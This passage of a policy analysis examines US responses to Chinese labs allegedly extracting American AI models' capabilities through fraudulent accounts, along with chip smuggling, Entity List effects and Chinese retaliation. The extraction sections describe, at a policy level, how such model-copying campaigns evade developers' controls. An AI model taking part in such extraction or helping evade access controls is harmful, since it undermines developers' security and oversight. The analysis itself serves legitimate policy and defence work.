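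A model's answers may not be trade secrets, because any paying customer can read them. Fedasiuk notes that American copyright law does not protect them either, because no human wrote them, but argues that the secret is the behaviour that emerges from millions of answers, which owners guard with paid accounts, usage limits and contracts. That argument is plausible but unsettled. American trade-secret law allows reverse engineering, which is close to what a distiller does, but forbids obtaining a secret by misrepresentation. The government would therefore have a much stronger case against a lab that used thousands of false identities than against one that broke the terms of use under its own name.

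IAPS wants Congress to declare in the House bill that everyone identified as an attacker has engaged in activity connected to significant trade-secret theft. That would make the 2022 act easier to use, but it would treat a minor breach of contract as theft.

### Inferring purpose from patterns

Both bills let officials infer that someone meant to train another model from the volume and timing of queries, their focus on particular capabilities, coordinated use of several accounts, and any match with another model's development schedule. A company that tests AI models could show most of these signs, and so could a translation business in Hanoi that sends millions of similar requests through ten office accounts.

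These signs are evidence only of purpose. Officials would also have to find a false identity, a bypassed control or a breach of the provider's terms, so the honest translation business would not count as an attacker, however odd its traffic. A safety tester who uses an alias to see how a model treats ordinary customers has less protection, because the alias could count as a false identity.

Chan compared the search for extraction among legitimate requests to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". Suppose 25,000 of a developer's 10 million accounts are fraudulent. A test that catches 95 per cent of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the others would flag 23,750 fraudulent accounts and about 49,900 legitimate ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged accounts would be legitimate. A suspicious pattern can justify an investigation, but a sanction requires evidence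 that connects the accounts to one another and to the lab.

Only the developer can easily supply that evidence. Fedasiuk wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (a government testing body) or a similar independent office to learn to verify attacks, so that the government does not sanction a company on its accuser's word. Maldonado asks Congress to require a public summary of the evidence for each name on the attackers list. The bills would instead limit disclosure, by barring Commerce from publishing a developer's confidential information without the developer's permission. Resources may also be short, since the Congressional Budget Office expects the House bill to add work for the equivalent of only five full-time employees.

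A sensible compromise is to let a cleared outside examiner inspect the developer's logs and publish a conclusion without the technical details. The accused lab could still dispute the finding, and the developer would not have to reveal its detection methods to people trying to evade them. The government should not base a sanction solely on evidence that the developer refuses to let anyone check.

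### When a breach of contract leads to sanctions

Maldonado mainly objects that terms of service are private contracts, which vary between companies and change often. Under either bill, a developer could add a ban on training to its terms and turn conduct that was lawful the day before into grounds for freezing a foreign company's property. It could also give one customer permission that it refuses another. Congress rarely lets a private company decide so much about who faces national security sanctions.

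The risk extends beyond Chinese labs, because any foreigner who carries out extraction counts as a person of concern. A doctoral student in Zurich who used 5,000 answers from a closed model to train a small grammar checker, in breach of the developer's terms, would count even if the student had used a real name and paid the bill. The House bill would let the president ignore the case. If Commerce identified the student under the BLADE Act, the president would have to freeze the student's property or send Congress a waiver. Officials would probably never pursue such a case, but a university lawyer might still tell the student to stop.

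Supporters reply that the bills protect research. FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group that endorsed the House bill in June, argues that it separates authorised distillation from theft. Both bills do exclude training that follows the owner's terms or has the owner's express permission. *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026), the announcement of the Senate bill from Senator Bill Hagerty's office, describes attacks that "typically" involve bypassed controls and fraudulent credentials as well as breaches of terms. Huizenga argues that it is critical to keep China from stealing American models because of their new cyber capabilities.

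These replies answer only part of the objection. The exclusion protects researchers whose work the developer approves, but independent researchers may want to expose a fault that the developer would rather keep quiet. If the typical attack involves fraud, as Hagerty's office says, a definition that requires fraud would still cover most of the attacks the sponsors want to sanction. Maldonado proposes a definition that requires both intentional account fraud and systematic extraction, and explicitly protects academic research, open-source development and security testing. This definition would exclude the Zurich student but still cover the conduct that Anthropic describes.

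A narrower definition would let a lab extract a model's capabilities under its own name without facing sanctions. But the developer could close the lab's account, and a Chinese-owned lab would have to hide its identity to get an account at a developer that refuses Chinese customers.

### What a sanction would cost a lab

An Entity List entry restricts a lab's chip purchases but not its chip rentals. BIS listed Zhipu in January 2025 for supporting China's military modernisation. Zhipu continued to release models, and Anthropic accused it of model extraction 20 months after the listing.

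Losing rented compute would hurt some labs more. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more than other Chinese developers on foreign data centres with advanced Nvidia chips. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said its major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all that capacity. BIS will decide case by case whether data-centre operators above the new limit may keep serving Chinese companies, so it could refuse permission to serve a lab that had continued extraction after an official warning. This would make access to rented chips depend on stopping extraction, a link IAPS recommended in the spring, without waiting for Congress. The effect would be smaller on Zhipu and DeepSeek, which have been working with Huawei on systems that use Chinese chips.

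Moonshot also releases its models' weights for anyone to download, and sanctions cannot undo those downloads. Other Chinese labs can learn from these releases, so capabilities that one company takes from an American model may spread to several that never opened a false account. American companies use the models too. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged in the spring that its latest product was based on a Moonshot model.

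A freeze would cut off money that a lab earns from paid access, hosting deals and licences abroad. According to Just Security, it would also raise hard questions for American firms that have built products on Chinese open models. OFAC could address these by issuing a general licence that lets companies keep using weights they have already downloaded but forbids new payments to the lab. That would still disrupt customers who pay the lab to run or maintain the model for them. Even a listing would make American cloud companies screen their customers more carefully, and industry groups have complained about the burden.

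The cost of a freeze depends heavily on the size of the company. Moonshot is a specialised AI developer, while Alibaba is one of China's largest companies and has a huge international business to protect. If Commerce confirmed the June allegation and attributed the campaign to Alibaba itself, the BLADE Act would require the president to freeze Alibaba's property or waive the sanction. A waiver would be more likely, given Washington's reluctance to sanction big Chinese banks.

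The Just Security article favors discretion over an automatic freeze because discretion gives officials something to offer a lab that stops. Others defend waivers for much the same reason. But the article also mentions the long history of weak American responses to intellectual-property theft, and officials can use discretion as an excuse to do nothing. Discretion is most useful after a first offence, when the threat of a freeze may still persuade the lab to stop.

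### Counting repeat offences when accounts are disposable

Developers can close an account in seconds, but the lab using it can open another almost as quickly. A House committee found that Chinese users kept their access to American models through proxies, resellers and foreign intermediaries after developers tightened their controls, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Counting each closed account as a violation would give Alibaba 25,000 violations for the alleged Qwen campaign. But if violations were recorded against accounts, no firm would count as a repeat offender, because each new account would start with a clean record.

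A better rule would count campaigns and assign each one to whoever directed it. A new campaign would count as a repeat only if it began, or continued, after the government had formally notified the lab. Suppose a lab called Linden uses 10,000 accounts to extract answers from an American model in March. BIS verifies the evidence and notifies Linden in June. In August Linden pays a reseller for 8,000 new accounts and uses them to extract answers from two American developers' models. Under this rule, Linden has committed one first offence and one repeat. The 18,000 accounts and the second developer affect how serious the offences are, but not how many there are.

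Under this rule, Moonshot is not yet a repeat offender. Anthropic accused it in February and September, Kratsios accused it in July of building a platform to copy an Anthropic model, and OpenAI has linked people associated with Moonshot to another attempt. These accusations may describe separate campaigns or parts of the same one, and no agency has published a formal finding. The State Department reportedly warned the Chinese government, but that would be a poor substitute for notifying the company.

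A reseller's violations should stay on the record of whoever controls the business, as with chip brokers. A developer's ban on a reseller should count as evidence of a violation but not as a violation in itself, since companies sometimes ban customers by mistake.

Investigators can make these connections only if they can compare records from several developers. A reseller banned by Anthropic may move its customers to OpenAI, and neither company would see the whole pattern. American developers share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, but uncertainty about antitrust law has limited what they exchange. In July, Senator Adam Schiff's office announced legislation to let developers share more about security threats (*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). Another bill, introduced in October, would have the National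 Institute of Standards and Technology work with industry to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for detecting them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. A shared definition would help investigators avoid counting a customer banned by one company as an attacker on another.

Congress could combine the better parts of the two extraction bills. After a first verified campaign, Commerce would publicly name and warn the lab, and the president could decide whether to impose sanctions. If the lab started again, BIS would have to list it and refuse permission for large new rentals of advanced chips, while the president would still decide whether to freeze its assets. Commerce should keep the record for five years, as OFAC generally does, because if the list covered only the past year, a lab could clear its record by waiting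 between major models.

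## Measuring the effect, and answering retaliation

When a listed company stops ordering chips, its owners may have left the trade or may be ordering through another company. BIS's records for the old company look the same in both cases. Officials therefore have to decide in advance what counts as success, and then look beyond the company they listed.

### Four outcomes of a sanction

Suppose Cedar, the imaginary reseller, smuggles 100 servers a quarter into China until BIS lists it. A new company run by the same family then smuggles 70 a quarter. Deliveries take six weeks longer, Chinese buyers pay 20 per cent more, and another reseller that had been considering smuggling decides against it. The listing cut the family's smuggling by 30 per cent, but counting only Cedar's shipments would put the cut at 100 per cent.

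| Outcome | Indicator | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The target stops | Controlled chips reaching any company the same people run | Buyers may have switched to legal chips |
| The target pays more or waits longer | The price in China compared with the price elsewhere, and weeks from order to delivery | World shortages and China's own import limits also raise prices |
| The trade moves to another firm | New firms with the same controllers, and shipments to transit countries | New data centres and stockpiling also increase shipments |
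| Others are deterred | Similar, unlisted firms that leave the trade or report themselves | Firms may be dropping lawful customers too |

Prices are the easiest of these to observe. CNAS found that smuggled chips in 2024 cost little more than chips bought legally in the United States and arrived within weeks, which suggests that enforcement then hindered smugglers only slightly. Two deals in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) point to larger mark-ups. In one, chips worth about $180 million at the manufacturer's price sold for $230 million, and in the other, chips worth about $50 million sold for $103 million.

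The premium now looks far higher. Sellers in China have offered servers with Nvidia's B300 chips for up to $3 million, against about $550,000 in the United States, according to *Чипове на Nvidia за $3 млн. стигат до Китай през подставени фирми*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa that relays New York Post reporting. But $3 million is the highest asking price, and Beijing itself had stopped the delivery of 600,000 H200s in November. Demand has also risen worldwide. Even servers with Nvidia's five-year-old A100 have tripled in price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Officials should therefore compare prices for the same server inside and outside China in the same week, using completed sales where they can.

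Legal sales can make a sanction look more effective than it was. When the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, in July 2025, demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall at first. Anyone who had sanctioned a large broker that month could easily have credited the sanction with the drop. Deliveries of the approved H200s would cause the same confusion.

Shipments to transit countries are even harder to interpret. Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia rose 366 per cent in the year to March 2025. Smuggling could explain some of the rise, but so could new data centres and, as Tom's Hardware suggested, buyers stocking up before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect.

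Comparing both countries' trade records gives a better clue to smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Importers have little reason to hide the servers from Chinese customs, since selling them is legal in China. Part of the $3.2 billion gap may have an innocent explanation, because customs offices often record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are going next. C4ADS, a research group that traces illicit networks, combined trade data with Chinese government records and found universities and research institutions acquiring restricted chips directly (C4ADS, 2026). Such records can identify the buyer even when the broker keeps changing its name.

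### Estimates of smuggled chips

No government has published a count of smuggled AI chips, so researchers extrapolate from court cases and press reports. Besides CNAS and Epoch AI, three groups have produced estimates. Epoch AI compares its estimate with one from the newsletter ChinaTalk. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) reports an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* reports one from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. Some estimates use "H100-equivalents", which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines as a chip's peak operations per second divided by those of an Nvidia H100.

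| Estimate by | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Institute for Progress | 2026 | 276,000 chips | Not reported |
| SemiAnalysis | Recent years | Over 1.5 gigawatts of chips | Not reported |

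CNAS used press reports to estimate ranges for parts of the smuggling trade, such as the number of sellers and the chips each one sold. Epoch AI, which reused these inputs, gives them as 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller per year. The geometric midpoints are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips, which multiply to roughly 117,000 chips a year. This total is an estimate rather than a count, and it would double if the typical seller sold twice as many chips. CNAS estimated that smuggling supplied between 1 and 40 per cent of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 per cent.

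Epoch AI blended two estimates. The first, based on alleged diversions outside China, was about 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the second, based on the resale market inside China, was about 700,000. The blended figure of 660,000 would be around a third of China's total compute and 3 per cent of the world's.

Two cases account for nearly 90 per cent of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents allegedly diverted. In the first, the Super Micro indictment alleges that $2.5 billion worth of servers went to a front company, but values those that reached China at only $510 million. In the second, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, and Nvidia later catalogued about 86,000 of them. The other 50,000 could be in China or in a warehouse, and Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none had been diverted.

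The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and reporters had found between 10 and 80 per cent of diversions. If they had found 100,000 chips, the true total would be a million at the lower rate and 125,000 at the higher one.

The other figures are weaker. The Institute for Progress assumed that smugglers would get 4 per cent of the chips American companies planned to make in 2026. SemiAnalysis has not explained its method. Tom's Hardware converts the 1.5 gigawatts into as many as 1.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, but omits the power used by the rest of each server. At 1.25 kilowatts per chip, which is typical for H100s when the whole server is included, the figure would be 1.2 million.

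Nvidia replies that recent court cases involved less than half of one per cent of controlled products, "a drop in the bucket". Nvidia counted only what prosecutors had found, while Epoch AI also tried to include what they had missed. Nvidia also says that tens of millions of its processors are in service in approved countries. Half of one per cent of 20 million would be 100,000 chips.

None of these estimates is precise enough to judge a single sanction. Epoch AI's range for 2025 runs from 189,000 to almost 1.3 million H100-equivalents, so the effect of a listing that stopped 50,000 would be too small to detect. The estimates also don't show how much of the smuggling repeat evaders did. Enforcement can make the problem look worse, because catching a repeat evader often exposes years of earlier deals and adds them to the known total.

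### What happened to listed companies and their suppliers

Researchers have better data on companies that BIS has listed by name. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, started with 1,227 Chinese names on the Entity List and found enough financial data for 149. They compared the change in each company's accounts after its listing with the change at similar companies that BIS had not yet listed. Listed companies' revenue fell by 58 per cent relative to the others, total assets by 36 per cent and employment by 33 per cent. Profit and the solvency ratio, a measure of whether a company can pay its debts, showed no significant change.

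The loss of revenue grew from 35 per cent in the first year to 82 per cent in the fifth, though only companies listed before 2020 have five years of data. The sample includes only companies with at least three years of accounts after the listing. This leaves out companies that soon closed, which partly explains the finding that listed companies stay solvent.

The study concludes that listed companies have few ways round their dependence on American supplies, but acknowledges that it could not systematically see whether they set up new, related firms. This is its most important limit for measuring repeat evasion. When about 200 former Sugon employees formed Nettrix, the study's method would have recorded a smaller Sugon, even if the same people were doing the same work. BIS listed Nettrix only in 2025, after the data end, so Nettrix could even have been one of the unlisted companies used for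 comparison, and its growth would then have made Sugon's decline look steeper. If a listed company's revenue falls from 100 to 42 and its replacement earns 50, their combined revenue is down 8 per cent, but the study would report a fall of 58 per cent.

American suppliers lose money too. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied 156 companies whose Chinese customers BIS had put on the Entity List or one of two smaller lists. In the 20 days after an announcement, the suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5 per cent more than market movements would predict. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and the total loss was $130 billion. Over the next three years, the suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 per cent and their employment by 6.6 per cent relative to exporters of similar size in the same industry that sold to unlisted Chinese customers.

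These suppliers also pulled back from Chinese customers that BIS had not listed. They ended 50 to 75 per cent more of those relationships than comparable exporters did, and began at least 60 per cent fewer new ones with Chinese customers. Some of this is useful deterrence, if the suppliers were avoiding customers who might have passed goods to a listed company, and some is lost lawful trade. The study cannot separate the two. Its data come from public sources such as company filings and press releases, which would rarely mention front companies.

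The listed Chinese companies found new suppliers at home, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Revenue rose at the non-American companies that already supplied them, especially those in countries allied with the United States. This is a strong reason to agree on a listing with allies before announcing it.

### What listing did to Chinese innovation

Studies of patents and research spending disagree. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2025), in *Technological Decoupling?*, matched 182 listed companies with others that had similar patent histories, from a sample of about 28,000. Listing reduced the number and quality of a company's patents, mainly among companies that had worked with American inventors. Chinese companies in fields that supply technology to the sanctioned fields filed slightly more patents, which is some evidence of substitution.

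Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, found the opposite for the listed companies themselves, whose patent applications and research spending both rose after they were added to the Entity List. They studied companies traded on mainland China's stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022. Such companies may find it easier to raise money for research, which could explain some of the difference.

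Researchers also disagree because they measure research effort differently. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found that listing reduced a company's total assets but did not significantly change its research spending. If a company spends 10 on research and its assets shrink from 100 to 80, its ratio of research spending to assets rises from 10 to 12.5 per cent without any extra research. They also found that companies facing a presumption of denial received more government subsidies, so the Chinese state bore some of the cost of the sanction.

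Patents are also an imperfect measure. Cao and colleagues judged quality by filings at American, European and international patent offices, but *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) reports that only 1 per cent of patents filed in China are also filed in the United States. A company may file fewer patents abroad because it has given up on selling there, even if its engineers are as capable as before.

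### How China retaliates

China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 lets the government refuse visas to people who help make or carry out "discriminatory" foreign measures, freeze their property in China and forbid dealings with them. It also lets Chinese companies sue anyone who harms them by carrying out such measures. A server maker with a factory in Suzhou could therefore face an American fine for supplying a listed customer and a Chinese lawsuit for refusing. Many such companies would probably refuse the order and give a commercial reason.

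China's commerce ministry also keeps an "unreliable entity list", whose rules date from September 2020, and a separate list of foreign companies that may not receive Chinese dual-use goods. In October 2025 it added TechInsights to the unreliable entity list and barred Chinese organisations from sharing information with the research firm, which had found TSMC-made silicon in a Huawei processor. These measures could discourage other private researchers from looking for evasion.

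Minerals give China more leverage. In December 2024, the day after BIS listed 140 companies in the chip industry, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips, optics and ammunition. In October 2025 it announced controls on foreign-made products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, which closely resemble the American foreign direct product rule. Both governments defend their controls on national security grounds.

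China's October controls came ten days after BIS issued the 50 per cent rule, which extended the Entity List's restrictions to more than 20,000 additional companies, according to The Wire China (2025). Both governments then suspended their measures. China's rules were so elaborate that they were probably already in preparation, so the timing does not prove that BIS provoked them. But the suspension showed Chinese companies that Washington will trade away a restriction under enough pressure, which weakens any threat that depends on the restriction lasting.

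The United States can limit this damage by treating individual cases differently from broad rules. A broad rule affects thousands of companies that have done nothing wrong, and governments can reasonably bargain over it. A listing based on evidence that one broker diverted chips twice should end only when the broker meets published conditions. Beijing is also less likely to restrict minerals over a reseller in Singapore than over a rule that covers much of Chinese industry. Before issuing another broad rule, the government should check how long American factories could run without the minerals China might withhold.

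### Whether sanctions speed up substitution

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has long warned that American restrictions encourage China to build competing chips. Huawei reportedly shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in the first half of 2026. According to The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026), Huawei says its next AI chip will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule.

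The number of chips exaggerates Huawei's progress, because each is less powerful than Nvidia's best. CNAS judged in 2025 that the best banned chip was two to three times as powerful as the best Chinese one. If that ratio still held, Huawei's 572,000 accelerators would have the computing power of about 190,000 to 290,000 banned chips, though both companies have released new chips since. Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia for training. By 2025 only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China had been trained on Chinese chips, and The Korea Times quotes an analyst at the research firm Omdia saying Chinese companies were still training on Nvidia's most advanced chips.

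Others reply that China was pursuing self-sufficiency anyway. Its "Made in China 2025" programme began in 2015, four years before BIS listed Huawei. According to figures in Hayakawa and Yang, Huawei's research spending rose 70 per cent between 2015 and 2018, 30 per cent in 2019, the year of its listing, and only 23 per cent over the next three years. Beijing has also held back H200s that Washington was willing to sell, which suggests that lack of access to American chips was not its only reason for wanting domestic ones.

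This reply is persuasive about the direction of Chinese policy but less so about its speed. Beijing may distrust the H200 because Washington has cut off supplies before, and Chinese companies that would have kept buying Nvidia chips have had to help make Huawei's usable. The controls probably sped up China's switch to domestic chips, but nobody knows by how much, because nobody can observe what China would have done without them.

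The general ban creates most of the demand for Chinese chips, and sanctions on repeat smugglers add only the demand that smuggled chips would have met. That added demand could be large even on Epoch AI's median estimate, but Huawei can meet it only as fast as its factories can produce more chips. In the meantime, a successful sanction would leave Chinese developers with less computing power.

### A review procedure

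BIS could judge its sanctions much better if it planned the measurement before each listing. As a baseline for the family behind Cedar, it would record every company the family is known to run and the chips each one bought over the previous 12 months, along with the routes, prices and delivery times. BIS would collect the same figures for several unlisted resellers of similar size, and note any legal sales or rule changes due in the coming year. It would keep the file secret until the listing to avoid warning the family.

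The unlisted resellers show what might have happened without the listing. Suppose shipments by the family's companies fall from 100 servers a quarter to 70, while the other resellers' shipments fall by 20 per cent because demand is weak. The family's shipments would probably have fallen to about 80 anyway, so the listing accounts for about 10 servers of the 30-server fall. If Cedar's customers moved to the other resellers, the comparison would overstate the effect, so BIS should also check where those customers went.

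| When | What BIS checks | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days after listing | New companies that share the family's staff, addresses or bank accounts | Whether to list them too |
| Six months | Prices, delivery times and routes, against the baseline and the other resellers | Whether the trade has slowed or moved |
| 12 months | All controlled chips reaching companies the family runs | Whether to escalate, keep or lift the sanction |
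| Every year after that | The same, as part of the committee's existing annual review | The same |

Some of these checks need physical evidence. Avellar and Grunewald give their highest rating for effectiveness to on-site inspections, random return requests and delay-based location checks. In a delay-based check, a trusted computer at a known place times how long a chip takes to reply. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre and has to go both ways, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds over fibre must be within about 500 kilometres of the computer. The check works only while the chip is running, so it would miss servers in a warehouse or on a ship.

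Under a random return request, the owner must send back particular chips at short notice. If a tenth of a company's chips are missing and BIS asks for 20 at random, the chance that at least one is missing is 88 per cent (1 − 0.9²⁰). With 30 chips it is 96 per cent.

Escalation should depend on what the family does. A high chip price in Shenzhen or a busy month at a Malaysian port justifies only an investigation. If any company under the family's control obtains controlled chips without a licence after the listing, BIS should seek a denial order against the people in charge, and OFAC should freeze their property if it has the authority. A false statement to inspectors should have the same result.

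The conditions for removal have to be within the company's power. Cedar can't retrieve servers from a data centre in Shenzhen, and it can't change Chinese policy, so its removal should depend on neither. BIS could publish conditions such as these:

- Cedar accounts for every controlled chip it has bought, by serial number, and says truthfully where the diverted ones went.
- It discloses who owns, finances and manages it, and removes the people who arranged the diversions.
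- It passes two unannounced inspections and one random return request within 12 months.
- Neither Cedar nor any company under the same control commits another violation for two years.

A company that meets the conditions should also get an answer. The export-control lawyer Doug Jacobson told The Wire China that a listed Singaporean client was "in limbo" when he asked senior Commerce officials to release it. Removal takes a unanimous vote of the End-User Review Committee, so any agency that votes against it should have to state in writing which condition the company has failed. The company should be able to reapply as soon as it has fixed that failure. BIS could also make removal conditional on a suspended denial order, which would take effect if the family started smuggling again under any name.
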